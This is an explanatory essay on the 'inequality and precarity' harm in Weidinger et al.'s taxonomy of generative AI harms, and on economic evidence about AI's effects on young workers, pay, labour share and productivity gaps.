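# Inequality and precarity as a harm of generative AI in the taxonomy of Weidinger et al.

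## What the category covers and the economics behind it

"Inequality and precarity" is one category in a taxonomy of the harms that generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, can cause. Thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind published the taxonomy in October 2023 in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023). They merged earlier lists of risks so that they could check which harms anyone had tried to measure, whether in the AI system alone, in the people using it or in the society around it. The taxonomy has six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety (leaks of private or hazardous information), malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Inequality and precarity belongs to the last area.

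The taxonomy defines this harm as "amplifying social and economic inequality, or precarious or low-quality work" and gives one example, lower pay and precarious conditions for creative professionals such as illustrators or sound designers. Precarious work has insecure tenure, unpredictable hours or pay, or weak protection. Job quality is broader and covers all aspects of a job, including pay, pace, autonomy, security and prospects. A permanent call-centre job can still be bad, and a freelance illustrator can love the work despite an unpredictable income.

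Because of the "or" in the definition, AI can cause this harm without widening inequality. If AI pushed the fees of well-paid freelancers down towards those of their worse-paid colleagues, the pay gap between them would narrow, but the well-paid freelancers' work would become more precarious. The description of the whole harm area mentions "negative impacts on employment", but the row for this category does not, so a layoff seems to belong here mainly when it widens inequality or pushes someone into worse work.

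### Borders with neighbouring categories

Three other rows in the same harm area are similar to "Inequality and precarity". One, on unfair distribution of benefits from model access, covers people who miss out because they lack the hardware, skills or internet connection. Its example is better hiring and promotion for those with access. Because that row describes a cause of inequality and "Inequality and precarity" describes an outcome, a pay gap caused by uneven access could be classified under either.

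The row on creative economies is about synthetic work replacing original work, with a growing sameness of style as its example. An illustrator whose rates fall belongs under inequality and precarity, and a culture whose pictures all start to look alike belongs under creative economies. (If a developer also trained a model on the illustrator's drawings without consent, that is a further category, in the harm area on human autonomy.)

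Weidinger and colleagues write that data annotators, who label examples and rate outputs so that developers can train and test AI systems, often work under precarious conditions. But they put the treatment of annotators in a separate row on exploitative data sourcing, which covers the labour practices that go into building AI. The inequality and precarity row covers the effects of the technology on people's lives. Evidence about annotators' pay therefore belongs under exploitative data sourcing.

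### The fuller statement of 2021

Much of the reasoning behind the row comes from an earlier report by an overlapping group. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) discussed the same worry under the heading "Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality". It covered only the operation of language models, so it left out the working conditions of annotators, whose work is part of training.

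Weidinger et al. began with unemployment and wages. Language models could automate tasks such as answering customers' queries, translating documents and writing code. Whether people lose their jobs as a result depends on how fast firms deploy the technology and how much demand remains for the tasks it cannot do, and Weidinger et al. thought both were hard to forecast. In their better scenario, employers retrain staff for more valuable work, and productivity and wages rise. In the worse one, employees lose their jobs or end up in narrow roles, such as checking a system's output for errors, where they learn little and the work is at high risk of being automated too. Weidinger et al. expected the outcome to vary with employers' willingness to pay for training and with employees' bargaining rights.

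Weidinger et al. judged the risk of widespread unemployment "relatively low" in the short to medium term, based on early uses of AI and on industrial robots. They saw a greater risk that the new jobs would include few highly paid "frontier" jobs in research and technology development and many low-paid "last-mile" jobs, such as monitoring a model's predictions. Income inequality could then grow while the unemployment rate hardly changed, so a steady unemployment rate is weak evidence against this harm.

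Weidinger and colleagues' remaining concern was working conditions. Robots in factories and warehouses had removed some dangers and some dull tasks, but some workers had also experienced a faster pace, tighter control, and less autonomy and human contact. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that customer service staff might see similar changes once they worked alongside better language tools, and might spend more of the day checking what the software had written.

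All of this was argument by analogy, so the 2021 report graded the risk as "anticipated", meaning that more work was needed to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances. The 2023 table marks its example as real, citing a news report about video game illustrators in China, but this mark applies only to that example, while the 2021 grade applied to the risk as a whole.

### Two occupations, then and now

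The 2021 report cited US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for two occupations to show how uneven the effects might be. The Bureau expected customer service jobs to decline by 2029 as automation spread, and translators' jobs to grow quickly despite better translation software. The Bureau has since replaced those projections.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2019–29 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
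|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −2% | −5.3% (2,666,000 to 2,524,100) |
| Interpreters and translators | +20% (from 77,400) | +2% (73,900 to 75,400) |
| All occupations | +3.7% | +3.5% |

The older figures for the two occupations appear in MyFuture's *Customer Service Representatives*, a careers guide, and in The NAJIT Observer's *A Look at Data on Changes in our Profession* (2021), an article for court interpreters. The newer ones come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* and *Interpreters and Translators*.

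The outlook for translators has changed most. Growth of 20% would have meant about 93,000 jobs by 2029, but there were fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2019. The Bureau now writes that AI is making translators more efficient. It still expects a little growth, partly because it judges that software cannot yet match human translators in most cases, but that judgement could soon be out of date.

Customer service employment has fallen faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected. An earlier edition of its *Customer Service Representatives* put the occupation at 2,982,900 jobs in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700 over ten years. The 2025 figure is already about 317,000 lower than in 2022, though revisions to the data may explain part of the difference. The Daily Herald reported that the Bureau's separate wage survey recorded a fall of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025.

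None of these numbers isolates the effect of generative AI. The 2% decline projected for 2019–29 already reflected self-service websites, mobile apps and automated phone menus. The pandemic also came in between, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2020) did not include its effects.

The row for all occupations barely changes between the two rounds, but it can't tell us whether mass unemployment is likely, because the method assumes full employment in the target year, as the technical note to the 2020 release explains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) describes its adjustments for new technology as generally conservative, made for instance when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. The Bureau still expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by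 2035, the most of any major group, and lists AI among the reasons. It adds that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design and media, the group closest to the taxonomy's example.

### The task model

Economists usually use the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to explain how a technology could make an economy richer but leave its workers worse off. The 2021 report cites their 2018 work in its discussion of unemployment. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a range of tasks, each of which either people or capital (machines and software) can perform. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. How workers fare depends on which of these tasks they still do.

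The authors line the tasks up on a scale from N − 1 to N, with the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage at the top. Capital does everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation moves I up. The invention of new tasks for people moves N up. The total that employers pay for labour is then

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added.

In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, labour's share is N − I, the fraction of tasks that people perform.

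Automation first displaces workers from some of their tasks. Suppose people perform 70% of the tasks in an industry with an output of 100, so that the wage bill is 70. If software takes over one-seventh of their tasks, labour's share falls to 60%, and at unchanged output the wage bill would drop to 60. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation lowers labour's share of the industry's value added regardless of how easily one task can substitute for another. The income goes instead to the owners of capital, and because capital ownership is more concentrated than earnings, this tends to widen inequality.

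Automation also raises productivity. Firms automate to cut costs, and the resulting growth in output increases demand for people in the tasks that remain. If output in the example rises from 100 to 105, the wage bill is 63, still 10% below where it started. Output would have to reach about 117 for workers as a group to break even. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about technology that is only slightly better than the people it replaces, especially where those people were paid little. It displaces a lot of labor but adds little productivity, so it can be worse for wages than a much more productive technology.

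New tasks work in the opposite direction, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. If enough new tasks are created to bring labour's share back to 70%, the wage bill at an output of 105 is 73.5, and workers have shared fully in the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. They also estimate that displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the three decades before they wrote, and that these changes, together with slow productivity growth, account for the slower growth of employment.

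The model has gaps that matter for this category. It covers how much employers pay for labour in total, but the split between wages and jobs depends on features of the labour market that the 2019 paper leaves out. It also does not distinguish between types of worker, so it cannot be used to predict whether the gap between well-paid and badly paid workers grows. That depends on whose tasks the software takes and who can do the new ones. The distinction between frontier and last-mile jobs is, in effect, a claim about who can do the new tasks. Checking a chatbot's answers counts in labour's favour like any other new task, because the model does not include job quality, and this job is monotonous, closely watched and a dead end.

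### The evidence from industrial robots

Industrial robots provide the closest thing to a test of the task model on a finished wave of automation. Weidinger and colleagues also relied on the analogy with robots in 2021, though they drew it from other studies. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets, with more and less exposure to robots. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The most exposed areas had not been on a different path before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were declining anyway, and the effect was distinct from that of other machinery and technology. Industries that adopted robots also had higher productivity and a lower labour share, as the task model predicts.

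MIT Sloan, the business school at Acemoglu's university, put the total at about 400,000 lost jobs and noted that the effects were larger in the areas where firms installed the robots. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 163 million jobs in the US economy in 2019. The robot evidence therefore fits the 2021 judgement fairly well, because the losses of work and pay were real but concentrated in particular places, and they fell far short of mass unemployment.

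It is much less clear how far the evidence on robots applies to generative AI. Robots took over physical tasks in manufacturing, and a factory has to buy and install each one, whereas a firm can give a language model to its whole office staff in an afternoon. Generative AI also affects different workers, such as translators and illustrators rather than welders. The robot estimates cover only employment and wages. For pace, control and autonomy, the 2021 report relied on separate research by Gutelius and Theodore (2019), so the job-quality part of the analogy has no comparable estimate.

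## The case that generative AI is making work less secure and less equal

The losses from industrial robots were concentrated in particular places. Those who argue that generative AI already causes inequality and precarity say its losses fall instead on beginners, freelancers and the low-paid. Employers can leave a trainee post unfilled, stop commissioning an illustrator or skip a clerk's raise without adding to the count of layoffs. If the argument is right, the harm could grow for years while national totals stay steady.

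A harm that cannot be seen in the totals is hard to disprove, so the argument needs data detailed enough to track the groups in question. Such data exist for beginners.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payrolls by three Stanford economists, first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million employees, and follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They rank occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with, and divide them into fifths. Exposure does not measure whether workers gain or lose. The economists then compare how employment has changed for each age group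 since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths since 2022. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

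These figures also explain how total employment can change so little. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers lowers total employment by only about 1%. Employment in the whole age group fell by just 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss.

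The shortfall has grown to 19%, from 15% in the data through July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures are not comparable with the 19% because they came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

Nearly all of the gap comes from hiring. Young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. This is an important limit on the evidence for "precarity", because exposed jobs became harder for young people to get, but those who already had one did not become more likely to lose it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so this pattern may not hold everywhere.

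The study's best evidence on how AI affects employment comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which records the tasks people bring to the AI model Claude and whether they hand over the task or work on it with the model. Where people mostly hand tasks over, each additional standard deviation of this use was associated with a drop of about 10% in employment for workers aged 22 to 25, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Collaborative use was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40 and had no clear effect on young workers.

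One explanation is that language models are good at what textbooks teach, which is most of what new graduates can offer. Older colleagues also have knowledge from practice. Consistent with this, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the economists adjust for the share of workers with degrees.

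Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and employment fell more steeply for young women. In occupations with few graduates, the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, so a few years' experience seems to protect people without degrees less.

The sample consists of full-time employees, a serious limitation here because it leaves out freelancers, including the illustrators in the taxonomy's example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they add part-time and temporary staff, but this still excludes illustrators who sell drawings to a games studio, because they are not on a payroll.

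### The dispute over the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Several other changes affected young office workers at about the same time.

Technology firms' overhiring during the pandemic and their later cutbacks do not fully explain the gap. It hardly changes when the economists exclude computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms.

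Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a US think tank, that rising interest rates may explain the gap. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The reply is good but incomplete, because their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020. Those changes mainly affected industries that produce goods, so the measure may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

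Remote work could also have made employers less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the payroll data and got the opposite result. AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires, and remote work did not. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and defined "junior" by role, whereas the payroll study defined it by age. Nobody has yet settled which data set is more reliable.

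The table shows how much the gap depends on these adjustments. It compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026, in firms that the economists could follow back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (significant only at the 10% level) |
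| All three together | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The main difficulty is education, since adjusting for it halves the gap. If AI harms recent graduates by replacing the knowledge people acquire at university, the adjustment removes some of the true effect. If something else hurt them, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones still fell behind, which pandemic schooling does not easily explain. But in occupations with many graduates, young people's employment fell whether exposure was higher or lower, which is hard to reconcile with the AI explanation.

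The decline is also harder to tie to ChatGPT's release than the timing suggests, because the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. Some 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their 2018–19 position, so a return to normal doesn't explain the whole loss.

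Two technical checks now give less favourable results. The first compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a firm's bad year cannot explain the result. In August 2025, this check showed young workers' employment 11.7 log points (about 11%) lower in the most exposed fifth of jobs. With the same rules for choosing firms, the updated data show a difference of 5.3 log points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is still 12.8 log points. Looser rules for choosing firms give statistically significant falls in both groups.

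The other check uses the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did well in the survey. Changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the 19% figure would overstate their loss.

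Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize their revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, and accept that readers can reasonably question how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it extends beyond their sample. The most defensible reading is that young people in the United States are finding it harder to enter office jobs exposed to AI, that AI is probably one of the reasons, and that the national effect is smaller than the headline number.

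### Slower pay growth for the low-paid

The payroll study finds little effect on pay. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, but the differences were small compared with those in employment. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and shares, so employers could have cut those without it showing in the data.

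Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found slower pay growth in exposed occupations and no significant overall effect on employment. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The affected group is occupations that scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index, meaning that people had used Claude for at least half of the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance. They combined these scores with official wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025.

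After 2023, real pay in the highly exposed occupations fell 6.7 points behind pay elsewhere. This is the total gap, because the regression measures the level of pay rather than its annual growth. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, pay in those exposed to AI fell behind by 10.7%. The estimate for the best-paid quarter was 2.8% and not statistically significant. For service occupations it was 24.3%, though Edlich and Slok advise caution about that number. If these results are right, AI is holding back pay for the people who earn least, which would be the most direct evidence of the harm that Weidinger and colleagues described.

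But the results rest on very few occupations. Fortune (2026) pointed out that only 11 of the 321 counted as highly exposed. That is an average of fewer than three in each of the four pay groups, so one unusual occupation could produce the finding for the lowest-paid. A similar distortion may have affected the second-lowest pay group, where the same method gives a relative fall in employment of about 40%, which would have been hard to miss if it were real.

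Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, also thinks the sample is too small to be convincing. His other objection is to comparing pay in exposed occupations with pay in other occupations. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, firms can spend the savings on other things, which raises demand for other workers. Pay in the exposed occupations then looks worse by comparison, but part of the gap comes from other workers' gains. The American broadcaster CNBC reported this objection in September 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 retold it in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026).

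A difference-in-differences estimate cannot distinguish a 6.7% loss in one group from a 6.7% gain in the other. If the gap came entirely from gains in the other group, Apollo's $28 billion "loss" would not have occurred. Pay would still have become less equal if the exposed workers were badly paid to begin with, and the taxonomy counts greater inequality as a harm.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether employers respond by hiring less or by paying less, and their methods explain only part of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count two-fifths of occupations as highly exposed, while Edlich and Slok count only 11 occupations, and the studies use different pay data. The loss of junior posts cannot explain Edlich and Slok's result, because fewer beginners on low salaries would push an occupation's average pay up.

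Other evidence on pay is limited. 凤凰网 also reports a February 2026 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which found no direct link between overall wages and AI exposure but found signs of pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience. Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the task model, told CNBC there was no convincing evidence yet of a significant effect on wages in any industry or group, though he saw growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. He expects the damage in the United States to eventually show up more in pay than in the number of jobs, because the labour market is fluid and the safety net is weak.

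### Why exposure alone does not predict pay

Exposure may be too crude a measure to settle the question. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that seemed likely to disappear when offices acquired computers. Over about 40 years, employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks grew by 175% while their wages fell by 13%.

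The difference comes from which tasks the computers took over. If software takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay falls. This adds to the task model, which accounts for how much work people keep but not how skilled that work is.

Both outcomes can count as harm under the taxonomy. The accounting clerks' path shuts beginners out, and the payroll data somewhat resemble the early stages of that path, except that pay has not yet risen. The inventory clerks' path creates jobs, so it would look like a success in employment figures, but experienced workers are no longer scarce enough to keep their pay up. The illustrators could face this second outcome if an image generator lets people with little training produce acceptable drawings.

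These data don't cover working conditions, the other concern in the 2021 report, because payrolls and wage surveys don't record pace, control or autonomy. Most recent research examines which workers employers want, and Brookings, another think tank, says many other ways AI could affect the labour market are under-explored by comparison. A customer service agent who keeps her job and salary but now spends the day correcting a chatbot's answers would count as unaffected in both the Stanford and Apollo studies.

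### Labour's share of output

The broadest argument is that AI moves income from people who work to people who own capital. *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an official figure of 53.8% in January for labour's share of US output, already the lowest since records began in 1947. By the second quarter of 2026, it had fallen to 52.8% in the non-farm business sector, according to 凤凰网's account of the CNBC report. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June.

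In the task model, labour's share falls when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, but it is still too early to blame AI. Labour's share has fallen markedly since the 1980s, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), so the decline began long before language models were available. Pay has also been weak recently for ordinary reasons, because wage growth is returning to its pre-pandemic pace and most new jobs are in lower-paid industries such as hospitality and health care, which pulls down the average.

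The measured effects of AI are also too small to account for the fall in labour's share. Apollo's exposed workers make up 3.7% of the labour force. If they earn average pay and lost 6.7% of it, with output unchanged, labour's share would drop by a little over a tenth of a percentage point, whereas it fell by a full point between the two reports. AI could have contributed in other ways, such as by making workers in general more cautious about asking for a raise, but nobody has measured that.

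Some economists blame employers' power over pay instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that policy decisions weakened workers' bargaining position and that technology has contributed little to slow wage growth. This argument is partly compatible with the worry about AI. The 2021 report also expected the outcome to depend on bargaining rights, and workers who cannot easily refuse worse terms have more to fear from any technology that makes them easier to replace.

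A smaller share of income for workers does not always mean lower wages, either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a working paper on the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised productivity enough to outweigh the smaller share.

Inequality can still widen in that case, because the owners of capital gain more. The bank Morgan Stanley calculated, according to Fortune, that a top-earning household could offset a 1% loss of labour income from AI if its investments rose by 4%. A household with no investments would bear the whole loss.

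## The case that effects are small so far, or narrow the gaps between workers

Two independent claims weigh against the evidence of harm. The first is that generative AI has barely changed employment or pay so far, which is supported by national employment records. The second is that it helps weaker workers most, and so narrows the gaps between them and their stronger colleagues. Support for this claim comes mostly from studies of how well people do a particular task.

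### Pay and jobs in Denmark

The American studies of payrolls and wages rank occupations by exposure to AI or by typical use of it, so they do not show whether a particular firm or worker used it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers about their use of AI. The surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The second round received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

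Humlum and Vestergaard use a difference-in-differences design to compare users of AI chatbots with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but this gap existed before the release and did not change afterwards. The study can rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction. It found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or who reported saving over an hour a day, and 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

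As in the American payroll study, early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark. But it fell no faster at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that AI adoption can explain only a small fraction of the decline. But their upper limit would let it explain 0.14 percentage points of a fall of about 0.6 points in the early-career share of employment, or nearly a quarter.

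The study also compares more chatbot use with less, since 41% of workers had used one at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, against 76% where employers encouraged it. And a firm might stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work soon, even if it hasn't adopted any yet. If firms in both groups did this, the comparison would not show the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such hiring freezes could explain the overall decline, though they doubt that AI has had much effect on non-users. The exposed occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and almost no non-users reported an effect on their pay.

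Hiring and firing cost employers about as little in Denmark as in the United States, so Danish institutions can't easily explain the employment results. They could do more to soften the impact of new technology on pay, because generous unemployment benefits make it easier for workers to refuse worse terms. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on earnings among software developers or marketing staff, whose pay is more flexible than teachers', but their estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

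A bigger problem is that the records end in December 2024, before agents that carry out long tasks by themselves were common at work. The American gap for young workers was still widening in 2026. The Danish results are good evidence that two years of chatbots had little effect on employees' pay, but much weaker evidence about the effects agents will have. The 11 occupations also did not include illustrators or translators.

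### New tasks and new occupations

Chatbots did change what people do at work. About 8% of users whose employers did not promote chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, and the share was about twice as high where employers did. Roughly 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of AI output or its compliance with rules. Many teachers, for instance, now check whether pupils wrote their homework with AI. One in ten teachers who had never used chatbots had extra work because of them.

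Some of these new tasks resemble the "last-mile" work that Weidinger and colleagues worried about in 2021, but it is unclear whether they make jobs worse. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to say the tools improved their job satisfaction, but a person can like the tool and still dislike checking its output.

Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. By December 2024, they had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link was strongest in IT support and, to some extent, office work, which people can enter without a formal qualification. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

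Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give people access to expertise they lack, which could reduce inequality. But starting a new occupation could also lead people to use chatbots, since newcomers have more reason to ask for help. The pay rise among people who switched can't be credited to AI either, because people often change occupation to earn more. Too few people switched to affect the average.

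### Jobs in Australia

In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026), the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh cites Australian data as a reason to doubt that AI is the main cause of weak hiring of young people. The data come from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and run to February 2026. DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) found that employment of people aged 20 to 24 had grown slightly faster than that of older people since ChatGPT's release, partly because of population growth. The share of young graduates in jobs that normally require a degree had risen from 51.1% to 52.2%, and employment of software and applications programmers had grown by 25%.

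But employment grew by only 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Routine office jobs were already declining before ChatGPT, so DEWR also compared each occupation with its own earlier trend. By this measure, employment was about 2% lower than expected in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average. This estimate is no longer statistically significant when DEWR uses either of two other exposure measures or leaves the pandemic out of the baseline. However, the link is clearer in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release, as would be expected if the effect were building slowly.

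Leigh is right that entry-level employment has mostly held up, but this does not contradict the American finding, which concerns young people in exposed occupations. The Australian survey is poorly suited to tracking age groups within occupations. DEWR cites a working paper by Gross (2026) that uses administrative records and finds some signs of lower hiring of younger exposed workers. DEWR did not examine pay or job quality.

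### How novices caught up in customer support

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps between workers is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), which studied 5,172 support agents for a company that sells business software. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered American customers' technical questions by chat. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 monitored the conversations and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. (Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the payroll study.)

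The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because each agent needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget limited the number of users. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The economists could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it, while adjusting for experience and for lasting differences between individuals. Because managers might have given their best agents access first, the economists also ran a check based on when each team first got access, and it also showed large gains.

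Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average with the assistant, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents with over a year's experience resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly.

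Novices gained most because of how the developer trained the assistant. The developer used past conversations labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to those of top performers, who tend, for example, to ask more questions before offering a solution. Novices therefore received suggestions based on the best agents' methods, while the best agents were mostly told to do what they already did. The weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of the stronger ones. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster during software outages than before they had it, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

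*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found shorter chats and higher customer ratings, along with signs that AI can disrupt top agents' work.

The American company's data also cover some aspects of job quality. The pace of work increased, as Weidinger and colleagues had suggested it might, because agents finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once. But customers became more polite, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%. Departures fell by about 40% among agents with less than six months' experience, though Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond are less sure of this result because the company may have favoured people it expected to stay when choosing who got the AI tool.

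### The gap between more and less educated workers

Agents hired for the same job at one company are already fairly similar. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, studied a wider gap, between people with different levels of education. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and randomly gave about half of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further degree. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a café, and had to work out the cause from a short report and reply with a solution.

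The table shows the average scores in standard deviations, with less educated people without AI at zero.

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI improved both groups' answers and closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. Another AI model scored the answers, but two students who graded a sample by hand, without knowing who had used AI, gave very similar marks.

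Much of this levelling came from the assistant's own writing. Among those who used it, 64% pasted its full text into their answers, and less educated people did so more often. When everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, the less educated people who had used the assistant still scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used it. The gap was 0.30 among people who never had the assistant, but the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant. Heavy users who had spent longer on the task did much better on these questions than heavy users who had rushed.

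The experiment gave both groups equal access to AI. If only the more educated people had used it, the gap would have been 1.38, two and a half times as large as with no AI. Cruces and colleagues cite evidence that more educated workers already use AI more. Employers can partly counteract this. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the Danish study, reported that employers' investments in chatbots narrowed the differences in use between demographic groups.

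AI does not always help the weakest most, either. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. In another study, an AI business adviser for entrepreneurs in Kenya helped those already doing well and harmed those doing badly. An entrepreneur has to judge which advice to follow, whereas the Argentine task came with all the necessary information. Cruces and colleagues also warn that more capable models could weaken or reverse their result.

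### From higher output to higher pay

Neither the customer-support study nor the Argentine experiment measured wages. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and thought the assistant might have increased those bonuses. They also said companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them, in which case agents would be working faster for the same pay.

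The economists estimate that the company could also have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. If better support does not lead customers to ask for more of it, the company needs fewer agents. Novices who keep their jobs may catch up with their colleagues while other novices are never hired, but a study of the agents' output would measure only the gains of those who have jobs.

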